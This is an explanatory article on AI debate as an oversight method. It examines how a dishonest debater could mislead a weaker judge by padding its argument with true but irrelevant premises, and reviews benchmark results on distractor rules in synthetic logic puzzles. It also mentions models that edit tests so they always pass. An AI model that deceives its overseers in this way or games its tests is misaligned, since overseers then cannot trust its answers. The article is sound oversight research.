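# Irrelevant premises in AI debate: a dishonest debater's tool and a test for judges

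## Debate, judges and deduction problems: the background

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of an AI system that knows more or reasons better than whoever is checking them. Two AI debaters argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. The debaters are supposed to expose each other's mistakes, but a debater arguing for the wrong answer can instead fill the exchange with true but irrelevant statements. Researchers can study which judges, if any, this tactic misleads by using small logic puzzles whose answers they know in advance.

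### Why two AIs would argue before a weaker judge

Much of the training of language models relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. This works even for some tasks the raters can't do themselves. For example, people who couldn't steer a robot through a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for raters to notice, in which case they reward an answer that only looks right. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, then at New York University, asked how you supervise a system on a task that you can't do.

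Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. It has become less hypothetical now that developers train models to write software on their own and to do research mathematics. In one example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), models trained on software tasks with slightly faulty set-ups often edit the tests so that they always pass, instead of solving the task.

An obvious remedy is a second AI that points out flaws, but its criticisms can be flawed too, and so can criticisms of those criticisms. Irving and colleagues turned this chain of criticism into a game. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains only what the other loses. Irving and colleagues suggested this instruction for a human judge: "The winner is the agent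 who said the most useful true thing." OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares debate to a courtroom, where jurors who lack the expertise of two opposing expert witnesses may still be able to tell which of them has the better argument.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and a hasty judge might stop there. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, even though nobody has compared the beaches or gone through the other destinations. If Alice had switched her answer to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali was better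 than Alaska. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and that path is informative about the rest because the debaters are skilled.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, self-play, in which copies of a model compete with each other, should push both debaters towards telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions that are still good ones: whether the claim holds outside statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better at persuasion and deception than they are.

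Some of the optimism comes from a mathematical analogy. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that returns true or false. Working alone on a question *q*, *H* can settle only easy questions. Give it one adviser, who supplies an argument *x*, and it can settle any question for which a checkable argument exists, because the answer is yes whenever some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. Now add an opponent who replies with *y* after seeing *x*. The condition becomes

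∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that some argument survives every possible reply. Each further round adds a layer. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, then optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a huge number. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge tests that number. With some additions and one primality test, the judge settles a count that it could never have carried out itself.

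The theorem idealises both the honest debater and the judge. It lets the honest debater compute for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption with protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. Later theoretical work has also examined obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer whose flaw neither the judge nor the opposing debater can locate. The theorem also assumes that the judge *H* applies its final test without error, whatever else the debaters have presented, so it does not cover a judge that extra material can confuse.

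Irving and colleagues worried about real judges. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may also lose track of a hundred-statement debate even if they could check each step on its own. The game also depends on judges accepting that a debater needs to expose only one bad point, however many points the opponent has made, and judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the convincing one.

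An irrelevant truth fits this convention badly, because the honest debater cannot refute it. It meets the "true" part of the judge's instruction but not the "useful" part. The honest debater has to show that the statement does not help support the conclusion, and to assess this, the judge has to follow the whole argument.

### What researchers compare debate with

To find out whether debate helps, researchers need to know how well the judge does without it. The simplest standard comparison is direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without help. The other is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge questions it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) set up consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert they cannot trust. Their consultant argues for the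 correct answer half the time and for the wrong answer the other half. It gets twice a debater's length allowance, so that the judge reads about as much per round as in a debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared all three protocols and cautioned that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. Direct answering is the more demanding comparison, and it shows whether debate makes the judge more accurate than it is alone.

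Debate setups also differ in who picks the sides. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. For experiments, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to be honest and one to lie, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater free to choose would choose honesty. Kenton and colleagues ran an assigned version and an "open" one, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other is assigned the opposite answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) went further and let a critic agree or disagree with the first model's solution. A "dishonest debater" is any debater that argues for the wrong answer, whatever its motive and whether it chose that side or was assigned it. This includes a model that is sincerely mistaken.

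### The gap between judge and debaters

Debate is worth studying only if the debaters have some advantage over the judge. In the Quanta article, Irving asked what "the dimension along which the debaters know more" is, and experimenters have given two main answers.

One way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to give them more information. In the original demonstration, the debaters saw a whole handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. Debate with six pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, a promising result for a toy experiment. Michael and colleagues did something similar with prose, using debaters who had read a science fiction story and judges who saw only the arguments and short quotations from it. This kind of gap is easy to create and control, but the debaters are then partly just retrieving text, and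 some of the judge's gain comes from access to that text.

The other answer is capability. Judge and debaters see the same problem, and the debaters are better at solving it. Kenton and colleagues argued that experiments should move toward this kind of gap, since a superhuman system would surpass people in reasoning as well as knowledge. Elasky and colleagues measured the gap by having each model solve the tasks alone. Across their five pairings, it ranged from 8.5 percentage points on programming problems to 50 points on abstract visual puzzles, where the debater solved 62.5% and the judge 12.5%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on general benchmark rankings instead, with one strong model as debater and both weaker models and human non-experts as judges. Such rankings are a looser measure of the gap,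 but they cover skills that a solve rate leaves out, such as persuasion.

Logic puzzles are an example of the capability gap, because the judge can see every fact and rule. A dishonest debater therefore risks being caught if it misreports them, but it can still choose which facts to discuss.

### Synthetic deduction problems

In a deduction problem, a solver is given some premises, which are facts and rules, and must decide whether a conclusion follows from them. The problem is synthetic if a computer program generates it. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version, in which a problem consists of a set of premises *P*, a candidate conclusion *C* and a label. The label is True if *P* entails *C*, False if *P* entails the negation of *C*, and Unknown if *P* entails neither.

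*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) includes an example about an individual named Fae. The rules are that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, mammals are vertebrates, vertebrates are animals, and animals are multicellular. The only fact given is that Fae is a cat. The task is to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false.

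The claim that Fae is not herbivorous is true, and the proof takes two steps. Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore, and because Fae is a carnivore, Fae is not herbivorous. The proof uses only three of the eight premises. A debater that has to defend the wrong answer can spend most of its speech on the correct observations that Fae is also a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, then slip in one bad inference about what animals eat. The opponent can attack only that inference, because the other statements are true.

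Researchers like such problems because the generator supplies the answer and a full proof, so they can see whether a model was right and at which step it departed from the proof. They can also adjust the difficulty. The early benchmarks ProofWriter and PrOntoQA (Saparov and He's generator) both stopped at five steps, according to the short history in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026). Zheng and colleagues vary depth from 5 to 20 and the number of distractors, which are deliberately added irrelevant rules, from 0 to 20. The Prolog benchmark instead makes every fact and rule necessary to the proof, so a model cannot solve a problem using only a few of them.

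Generated problems also make it harder for a model to succeed from memory. A model may have seen a fixed benchmark's questions during training, a concern that motivates *BeyondBench* (2025), but a program can generate new ones. A model may also rely on background knowledge instead of the rules, for example by answering the question about Fae from what it knows about cats. Invented categories prevent this because the model has no background knowledge about them.

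Knowing one proof, however, doesn't tell you what the problem requires. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of six premises: *a* is true, *a* implies *b*, *b* implies *c*, and so on up to *f*. The generator's proof of *f* applies the rules one at a time, in five steps. A reasoner that can also merge neighbouring implications before applying them has 42 minimal proofs available, and no step is common to all of them. In one widely used dataset, problems with a stated depth of five force only about two particular steps. But all 42 proofs use all six premises. This is reassuring for questions about irrelevance, because the premises a problem needs can stay the same even when the steps depend on the reasoner's inference rules.

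These puzzles are very different from a dispute over medical evidence or a software design, where nobody has an answer key. Accepting that difference makes it possible to say with certainty which statements in a debate were irrelevant.

### The argument in four premises

The suspicion that irrelevant material helps the wrong side comes down to an argument:

1. Irrelevant premises make models err when they solve problems alone.
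2. A judge reading a debate has the same weakness.
3. A dishonest debater can choose and place such premises to its advantage.
4. The honest opponent's reply does not fully undo the harm.

**Conclusion:** irrelevant premises are a working tool of dishonest debate, and planted distractors are a fair test of judges.

Premise 1 is about answering directly, without debate, so the step to premise 2 is less certain than it looks. A judge only has to choose between two answers, and two debaters direct its attention, so it might avoid errors it would make alone. It might also do worse if it mistakes a longer case for a stronger one. Premise 3 requires a debater skilled enough to find an irrelevant truth that will mislead this particular judge, which may be harder than inventing a falsehood.

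Premise 4 conflicts with the debate proposal, which relies entirely on the opponent to counter misleading arguments. If the honest debater can reliably undo the damage with one sentence ("none of that bears on the question"), then irrelevant premises are dangerous in consultancy but only a nuisance in debate.

The four premises are not enough to support the second half of the conclusion. A generator places distractors without knowing who will read them, while a debater chooses them to suit its audience. A judge could resist a generator's distractors and still be misled by a debater's, so planted distractors are a fair test only to the extent that they affect the judge in the same way as a debater's.

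## What makes a premise irrelevant

To test whether irrelevant premises help a dishonest debater, researchers first need a way to identify them that doesn't depend on judges' reactions. In a deduction problem, they can use entailment.

As before, let *P* be the set of premises and *C* the candidate conclusion. A subset of *P* settles the question if it entails *C* or entails the negation of *C*. The subset is minimal if it settles the question but would stop doing so if you removed any one of its members. A premise is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal subset.

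The idea has a precedent in Lakemeyer's 1997 work, which *A Logical Study of Partial Entailment* (2014) restates. Lakemeyer counted a formula as relevant to a set of variables if at least one minimal explanation of the formula mentions one of those variables. An explanation is a set of assumptions that, added to what you already know, would entail the formula. The definition above applies the same test to premises already put forward.

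### The Max example

Here is a small problem in the style of PrOntoQA, with invented categories:

- Max is a wumpus.
- Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- Every tumpus is a rompus.
- No rompus is fruity.

Is Max fruity? No: Max is a wumpus, so a tumpus, so a rompus, so not fruity. Now add three distractors:

- Every yumpus is fruity.
- Every tumpus is a dumpus.
- Every zumpus is a lorpus.

If any one of the four original premises is removed, the question can't be settled, even with all three distractors kept. Without the fact about Max, he could be a fruity yumpus or something that isn't fruity. Without "every wumpus is a tumpus", Max is a wumpus and nothing more follows. Without "every tumpus is a rompus", he is a tumpus and a dumpus, but no rule connects either category with being fruity. Without "no rompus is fruity", he is a rompus that may or may not be fruity. So any subset that settles the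 question must contain all four. Since those four also settle it by themselves, they are the only minimal subset. None of the distractors is in it, so all three are irrelevant.

You can still infer from the distractors that Max is a dumpus and, once you know that he isn't fruity, that he isn't a yumpus. Both conclusions are true, but neither helps to answer the question.

A premise is irrelevant only relative to a question. If the question were "Is Max a dumpus?", then "every tumpus is a dumpus" would be essential and "no rompus is fruity" would be irrelevant. Zheng and colleagues overlook this in their formal definition of a distractor rule, which requires that adding the rule leave the correct label unchanged "for any conclusion". Taken literally, this excludes nearly every useful distractor, because one possible conclusion is the rule itself. Adding the rule makes that conclusion True,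 so it must have been True already, and only rules that the other premises already entail would qualify. Their generator instead builds distractors out of new categories, so the sensible reading is that the label of the question actually asked must stay the same.

The definition is also of little use to a judge when the right answer is Unknown. If you delete "no rompus is fruity" from the problem, no subset of the premises settles the question, so there are no minimal subsets and every remaining premise counts as irrelevant. That is technically correct, but the judge still has to look through all the premises to establish that neither True nor False follows.

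### Why the kind of distractor matters more than the number

"Every zumpus is a lorpus" is a disconnected distractor, meaning that it shares no term with the chain that settles the question. Adding 128 rules like it makes the problem much longer, but you can't derive anything new about Max, because he is not a zumpus or anything else those rules apply to. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) built problems this way in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, mixing between 1 and 128 rules about unrelated entities into a fixed four-step chain.

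The other two distractors are connected, since each shares a term with the chain or with the question. To see what connected rules can do, take a four-step chain and give each category along the way three outgoing rules instead of one, all leading to new categories. Give the new categories three outgoing rules as well, and continue to the fourth step. A solver who starts from Max and derives everything possible gets

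3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

facts about him, along 81 different paths. Only one path ends at the category in the question, so a solver who chose at random at each fork would find it one time in 81.

This problem has 120 rules, one for each derived fact. Four belong to the chain and 116 are distractors. Each of these distractors adds a derivable fact, whereas the larger set of 128 disconnected rules in the other problem adds none.

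A solver can also work backward from the question. They look for a rule that ends in the queried category, then for a rule that ends in that rule's condition, and so on until they reach something already known about Max. In the branching problem, only one rule leads into each category, so the backward search takes four steps and the solver never has to choose between rules. They still have to scan the list of rules at each step, so the problem does get longer to read. The program that Saparov and He use to check a model's proofs also works backward, starting from the statement to be proved and looking for rules that could produce it.

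Working backward protects a solver from only some irrelevant premises. If the construction were reversed, so that three rules led into every category, the backward search would face 81 paths and the forward search only one. "Every yumpus is fruity" is a small example of this. A solver who starts from Max never encounters it, because Max is not a yumpus, but a solver who starts from "fruity" finds two rules that mention the property and has to work out which applies. "Every tumpus is a dumpus" has the opposite effect, since it adds a branch only to the forward search.

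Generators produce both kinds. Zheng and colleagues make some of their distractors by copying a rule from the chain and replacing one of its terms with a new one. For example, "every wumpus is a tumpus" could become "every wumpus is a dumpus", which misdirects a forward search, or "every yumpus is a tumpus", which misdirects a backward one. They make the rest by writing new rules around terms from the chain. They also checked that these rules, not the added length, hurt one weak model's performance by substituting about the same amount of filler text.

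Saparov and He added a distractor for a different reason. Without one, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, could predict the true or false label almost perfectly, because the queried property appeared in only one rule. In the Max problem without its distractor, you could notice that "fruity" occurs only after "no" and guess the right answer without reading anything else. They therefore added a rule that gives the opposite property to a new, unrelated category. In the Max problem, that rule is "every yumpus is fruity". It makes the problem a fairer test of reasoning even if it confuses nobody.

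### Irrelevant, false, redundant, contradictory, misleading

People often use these words for the same complaint about an argument, but a judge should respond to each problem differently.

Whether a premise is irrelevant doesn't depend on whether it is false. All three distractors in the Max example are true within the puzzle. Saparov and He generated some problems by scrambling the relations between real categories, so a premise might read "all mammals are cats". That is false in the real world, but if it lies on the chain, a solver who discards it will get the wrong answer.

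Redundant premises are harder to distinguish from irrelevant ones. Suppose you add "no wumpus is fruity" to the Max problem. You can now reach the answer from either the original four premises or just "Max is a wumpus" and "no wumpus is fruity". Both sets are minimal, so all five premises are relevant, even though you could delete either the new rule or "every tumpus is a rompus" without changing the answer. This is why the definition refers to minimal subsets. A simpler test, checking only whether the answer changes when you remove a single premise, would class every rule in this version as irrelevant, although you can't answer the question if you remove all of them.

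Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *BoardgameQA*, call a fact or rule distracting if it does not appear in the proof and does not change the label. Their test differs from the minimal-subset definition only when there is a second proof. If the generator recorded the long proof about Max, "no wumpus is fruity" would count as distracting, even though a debater who cited it would be making a good argument. Researchers should therefore check for alternative proofs before scoring debaters or judges on whether they rely on distractors.

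The definition gives the wrong result when premises contradict each other. In classical logic, an inconsistent set of premises entails every statement (the principle of explosion). If we add "Zed is a lorpus" and "Zed is not a lorpus" to the problem, together they entail that Max is fruity. Neither does so alone, so they form a minimal subset and count as relevant to Max, which is absurd. *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (Borg and Straßer, 2018) studies this problem in formal models of argument and shows that classical entailment avoids it if only arguments from consistent premises are allowed. The same restriction works here, so only consistent minimal subsets should count.

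The repair doesn't help when the premises contradict each other about Max himself. If the problem also contained "every dumpus is fruity", one consistent set of premises would entail that he is fruity and another that he isn't. "Every tumpus is a dumpus" would then be relevant, and the question would have no single right answer. Islam and colleagues included problems of this type, in which a premise contradicts a conclusion reached partway through the chain. They scored "Indeterminate" as correct, but acknowledged that this was a convention and that their prompt never told the models to use that label when premises conflict. Instruction-tuned models almost never gave that answer.

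In Saparov and He's work, "misleading" is a technical term for steps, not premises. A valid step is misleading if it starts from the correct proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. Going from "Max is a tumpus" to "Max is a dumpus" is an example. The rule about zumpuses can't produce a misleading step, because nobody can apply it to Max.

In the ordinary sense, a premise misleads if it causes someone to believe something false. This depends on the reader, since a distractor may fool one judge but not another. A relevant premise can also mislead if a debater quotes it without the premise that should accompany it. The definition of irrelevance deliberately leaves open whether irrelevant premises mislead judges, so that experiments can test this.

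### Irrelevant as logic, relevant as evidence

There is another common notion of irrelevance, which concerns probability. A piece of information *E* is evidentially irrelevant to *C*, given background knowledge *K*, if learning it leaves the probability unchanged:

Pr(*C* | *E*, *K*) = Pr(*C* | *K*).

Even in the Max problem, a premise can be irrelevant under one notion and relevant under the other. Suppose a reader knows only that Max is a wumpus. They don't know whether he is a yumpus or whether he is fruity, so they give each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, which makes the probability that he is fruity 1/2. Then they read "every yumpus is fruity". This rules out the combination in which Max is a yumpus but not fruity. He is fruity in two of the remaining three, so the probability rises to 2/3.

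The reader has moved toward the wrong answer because of a logically irrelevant premise, even though they reasoned correctly from what they knew. Once they combine the four premises that settle the question, the probability of "fruity" drops to 0 and the yumpus rule makes no further difference. A judge who has not yet combined those premises therefore has some excuse for leaning toward "fruity". A judge swayed by the rules about dumpuses and zumpuses would not have this excuse, because under the same kind of starting assumptions those rules leave the probability at 1/2.

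A relevant premise can also leave a reader's belief unchanged. "Every tumpus is a rompus" is logically essential, but a reader who hasn't yet seen a rule about rompuses and fruit learns nothing from it about whether Max is fruity. "No wumpus is fruity" is also relevant, but it can't change the mind of someone who has already worked through the long chain.

Logical irrelevance doesn't depend on reading order or on anyone's starting probabilities, but it is useless for most real disputes. In the debate over a vacation in Alaska or Bali, no set of statements entails that one destination is better, so by the minimal-subset definition everything either debater said was irrelevant. A judge in such a debate has to ask whether a statement should change the probability of an answer, and by how much.

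### Rules with exceptions

A judge who has verified the four premises about Max can stop reading. If the premises are consistent, nothing else in the problem can change the answer, however many rules there are. Logicians call this property monotonicity, meaning that adding premises never takes away a conclusion you could already draw. It makes an honest debater's job easier, because they only have to present the chain and let the judge check it.

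Many ordinary rules don't work like this because they have exceptions. Reasoning with such rules is called defeasible. Kazemi and colleagues represent it with a set of facts, a set of rules and a list of priorities between rules. In their example, Tweety is a penguin, penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. The last rule has priority over "birds fly", so Tweety does not fly.

Suppose that "rompuses are not fruity" is a defeasible rule, and that the Max problem also contains a higher-priority rule, "dumpuses are fruity". The premise "every tumpus is a dumpus" did not affect the answer in the original problem. Here it makes Max a dumpus, so the higher-priority rule applies to him and the correct answer changes from no to yes. A judge who had dismissed that premise as a distraction would be wrong.

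The definition of irrelevance needs different wording here. The premises "Tweety is a penguin", "penguins are birds" and "birds fly" are enough by themselves to conclude that Tweety flies, which is wrong. So a minimal subset no longer guarantees the verdict for the full problem. We can instead call a premise irrelevant if adding it to any selection of the other premises never changes the verdict (yes, no or open). For consistent premises without exceptions, this agrees with the original definition. Adding a member of a minimal subset to the rest of that subset settles an open question. Conversely, if adding a premise settles an open question, the enlarged selection must contain a minimal subset that includes that premise.

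This rewording preserves the notion of irrelevance, but it doesn't restore the judge's freedom to stop reading. For example, in one problem from BoardgameQA, Kazemi and colleagues' dataset about animals playing a board game, the frog has $81, the lion $48 and the dog $3. Under one rule, the frog builds a power plant near the cat's green fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined, which it does. A higher-priority rule forbids anything that attacks those fields from building the plant. The correct answer is that the frog builds it, because nothing in the problem implies that the frog attacks the fields.

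The rule about attacking never applies, so it doesn't affect the answer. But the judge can know this only after trying and failing to prove that the frog attacks the fields. Kazemi and colleagues call this a Type2 conflict. In a Type1 conflict, the rule that supports the answer has the higher priority, so the judge can ignore the other rule. The models they tested did slightly better when most conflicts were Type1.

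The generator makes Type2 conflicts look serious. It works backward from the question, choosing a rule that would answer it and then rules that would establish that rule's conditions. When it reaches the required depth, it writes down the remaining conditions as facts. At each step it may add a conflicting rule. If that rule has the higher priority, the generator supports all but one of its conditions, so the rule doesn't apply. An honest debater who calls such a rule irrelevant has to name the missing condition, and the judge has to confirm that it is missing.

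Some premises are still safe to ignore. Borg and Straßer prove that, under certain conditions, adding premises that share no vocabulary with the question or the original premises never changes what follows, a property called non-interference. This holds even when new information can defeat old conclusions, so a judge could still discard "every zumpus is a lorpus" without much thought. However, their proof covers systems without priorities between rules, and BoardgameQA has priorities.

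BoardgameQA also leaves out background knowledge that the solver must supply, so shared vocabulary is an unreliable guide to whether a premise is relevant. Kazemi and colleagues give "the frog has a knife" as an example of a distracting fact in the frog problem. Other problems in the dataset have rules about animals with "a sharp object". If the frog problem had a rule that any animal with a sharp object attacks the cat's fields, the knife would reverse the answer, even though the word "knife" does not appear in the rule.

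Even a careful reader can lose track of these conditions. *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a write-up of a small project that ran debates on BoardgameQA, includes a problem about whether a mermaid reveals a secret to a llama. One rule implies that she doesn't, because a dove takes over the emperor of the mouse. A higher-priority rule implies that she does if she negotiates a deal with the woodpecker and doesn't build a certain power plant. Her notebook is small enough to trigger another rule, which implies that she doesn't build the plant. The write-up gives the answer as "proved", meaning that she reveals the secret. But none of the printed facts or rules implies that she negotiates with the woodpecker, so the higher-priority rule doesn't apply and the printed premises support the opposite answer. Either a fact is missing from the printed problem or the stated answer is wrong.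 On the printed premises, the notebook is irrelevant because the higher-priority rule fails whether or not she builds the plant, but a reader who overlooks the woodpecker condition would think the notebook mattered.

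## Distractor rules in synthetic deduction problems

Premise 1 of the argument is that irrelevant premises make models err when they solve problems alone. Deduction puzzles are a good first test of this, because whoever generates a puzzle knows which premises it needs. Researchers have run such tests on models from 2022 to 2026. The effect appears much milder in the recent results than in the early ones, but the problems changed along with the models.

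### How PrOntoQA builds a problem

Saparov and He's generator begins with an ontology, a small hierarchy of categories. They limited it to a single line of three to ten categories, such as cat, carnivore, mammal and vertebrate. A category can have a property, such as "not herbivorous" for carnivores. The generator picks a starting category at random, adds a premise that some individual belongs to it, and moves up the line one rule at a time until the proof is long enough. Then it writes out the whole hierarchy as sentences and adds a true-or-false question about the proof's conclusion or its negation.

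Since the generator writes out the whole hierarchy, most problems contain irrelevant premises even without a planted distractor. The proof doesn't need the rules below its starting category or above its end point, or the properties that the question doesn't ask about. In one problem from Saparov and He, Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The proof goes from zumpus to tumpus, wumpus, impus and dumpus, and dumpuses are not hot. It uses six of the eighteen premises. Of the other twelve, only "every yumpus is hot" is a planted distractor.

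They added the distractor to block the shortcut described earlier, which let InstructGPT guess the label almost perfectly. This makes later experiments that compare problems with and without distractors harder to interpret. If accuracy falls when researchers add distractors, the extra rules may have confused the model's reasoning, which would support premise 1. But the model may also have been guessing all along, and the drop would then show only that the guess stopped working.

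### Leaving the proof and failing to return

Saparov and He prompted models to reason step by step in writing before answering, a format known as chain of thought. Each prompt contained eight worked examples followed by a new problem. A program translated every sentence of the reasoning into logic and checked whether it followed. The researchers ran 48 experiments of 400 problems each, with proofs of one, three or five steps. Among the models they compared, only the most capable version of InstructGPT did better than chance, so the main findings are about that model.

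On five-step problems about invented categories, about 93% of the model's individual steps followed strictly from what came before. But its accuracy on those problems fell to roughly chance when the rules appeared in the reverse of the order the proof used them in. When a proof failed, the model most often first left the correct path by taking a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. Smaller models were more likely to go wrong first by skipping a step or making an invalid one.

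The problem about Alex shows how a single unhelpful step can ruin a proof. InstructGPT correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus. The rule that dumpuses are not hot would then have finished the proof, but InstructGPT used the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses and went on to conclude that Alex is a numpus, where the hierarchy ends. It then invented a rule, "numpuses are jompuses", that took it back to the bottom of the hierarchy. From there it climbed to zumpus, where it had started, noted that Alex is feisty, and wrongly answered that "Alex is hot" is true.

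InstructGPT went wrong at "dumpuses are vumpuses", a rule that the generator produced as an ordinary by-product and that branches off the proof just before its last step. The planted rule about yumpuses had no visible role in the error.

The model sometimes took unhelpful steps and still produced a correct proof, but the longer it spent away from the correct proof, the less likely it was to return. Saparov and He tried two remedies on 100 five-step problems, and neither significantly improved on the model's usual score of 54.5%. It scored 56% when they sampled 40 answers to each problem and chose the proof with the highest total probability, and 55% when they changed the worked examples to show a search that backs out of dead ends.

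In one of the sampled problems, a planted distractor may also have done harm. The rules imply that Polly is a yumpus, and yumpuses are angry. In two of the three printed answers, InstructGPT continued past "yumpus" and ended with an invented rule, once that wumpuses are not angry and once that rompuses are not angry. The problem described only one category as not angry, the dumpuses in the planted distractor, and InstructGPT may have taken the property from there. Two samples can't establish this, but if it is right, a distractor can lead a model to a wrong conclusion even when the model never applies the distractor rule.

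The model was much harder to mislead when the problems used real categories and true rules. It also did as well on five-step problems as on three-step ones, probably because it could use what it already knew about animals to skip steps.

### Adding distractors on purpose, 2023 and 2024

Other researchers soon began using distractors to make problems harder. McGinness and Baumgartner (2024), in *Steamroller Problems*, used PrOntoQA to test models from December 2023. To choose their settings, they first compared problems with and without distractors, using scrambled hierarchies of real categories and without asking the models for reasoning. They report that distractors lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 68.6% to 48.7%, which is no better than guessing, and GPT-4's from 97.4% to 83.3%.

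These averages need some care. The 68.6% doesn't match the paper's own breakdown by proof length, which averages 77.6%. The problems without distractors also had one to five steps, while those with distractors had one to three. The breakdown for GPT-4 allows a fairer comparison:

| Steps in the proof | GPT-4, no distractors | GPT-4, with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 94% |
| 2 | 97% | 85% |
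| 3 | 99% | 71% |

Distractors made almost no difference to scores on one-step problems but lowered them by 28 points on three-step problems. There were also many more distractors than in the original design, and the prompts were about three times as long. In one printed example, Alex is a sheep and the question is whether Alex is luminous. The proof uses the rules that sheep are felines, felines are snakes, and snakes are luminous. The problem also states that sheep are mammals, felines are carnivores, snakes are cats and animals, and Alex is a vertebrate. Thirteen of the seventeen premises are irrelevant, and most of them let you derive something true about Alex.

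McGinness and Baumgartner point out that, without distractors, a model can get the answer by counting how often "not" appears. GPT-4's 99% on three-step problems may therefore come partly from guessing, so the table doesn't cleanly demonstrate premise 1. The extra rules may have confused GPT-4, or they may have exposed that it could never do three steps without writing them down. Telling these apart would require three-step problems with just the one guard rule.

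In their main experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on the hard version rose to 94% when the prompt contained one worked example and asked for reasoning, and to 98.7% when the prompt explained how to work backward from the question. The second result fits the earlier point that a backward search avoids most of the forks when rules branch forward. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini Pro scored 56% when told to work backward. The experimenters tried between two and ten prompts for each strategy and kept the most accurate, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

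When GPT-4 worked forward and answered correctly, it stated 98% of the facts that the proof needed, but on average only 43% of the facts it stated belonged to the proof. InstructGPT was much less able to reach the right answer after deriving irrelevant facts. Recovering from an unhelpful step may therefore matter more than avoiding one.

The cleanest evidence from this period comes from *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024). The study used problems whose proofs need 4 to 12 rules and added 0, 5 or 10 distracting ones. It listed the needed rules either in the order the proof uses them or in various other orders, with the distractors mixed in. The conclusion always followed from the premises, so a model could have guessed the label. But the study gave credit only for a completely valid proof, which rules out the guessing that complicates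 the PrOntoQA comparison.

Here are the results for proofs that need 12 rules:

| Model and order of the rules | No distractors | 5 distractors | 10 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, proof order | 96.5% | 80.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | 80.8% | 57.2% | 40.0% |
| PaLM 2-L, proof order | 88.0% | 64.0% | 36.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, shuffled | 66.5% | 38.2% | 18.2% |

Adding ten distractor rules lowered GPT-4-turbo's accuracy by 39 points, even when the needed rules came in the most convenient order. Google's PaLM 2-L lost more than half its accuracy.

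Chen and colleagues conclude that distractors magnify the effect of premise order. In percentage points, this holds only up to five distractors. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy gap between proof order and shuffled order widens from about 16 points with no distractors to 23 with five, then shrinks to 17.5 with ten because its proof-order accuracy is already lower. As a share of proof-order accuracy, however, the gap grows from 16% with no distractors to 30% with ten. PaLM 2-L follows the same pattern.

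The order effect plausibly arises because models tend to use rules in the order in which they read them. When the next rule doesn't apply yet, a model may invent the missing fact so that it does. In problems with 12 needed rules and no distractors, invented facts were usually the most common error. A distractor that never applies would presumably make the same mistake more likely, although the published error analysis covers only problems without distractors.

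Placing the needed rules at the beginning, middle or end of a problem changed PaLM 2-L's accuracy by a few points at most, so the study ruled out their position as the reason distractors harmed the model. Models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text, but even the longest problems here were no more than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words).

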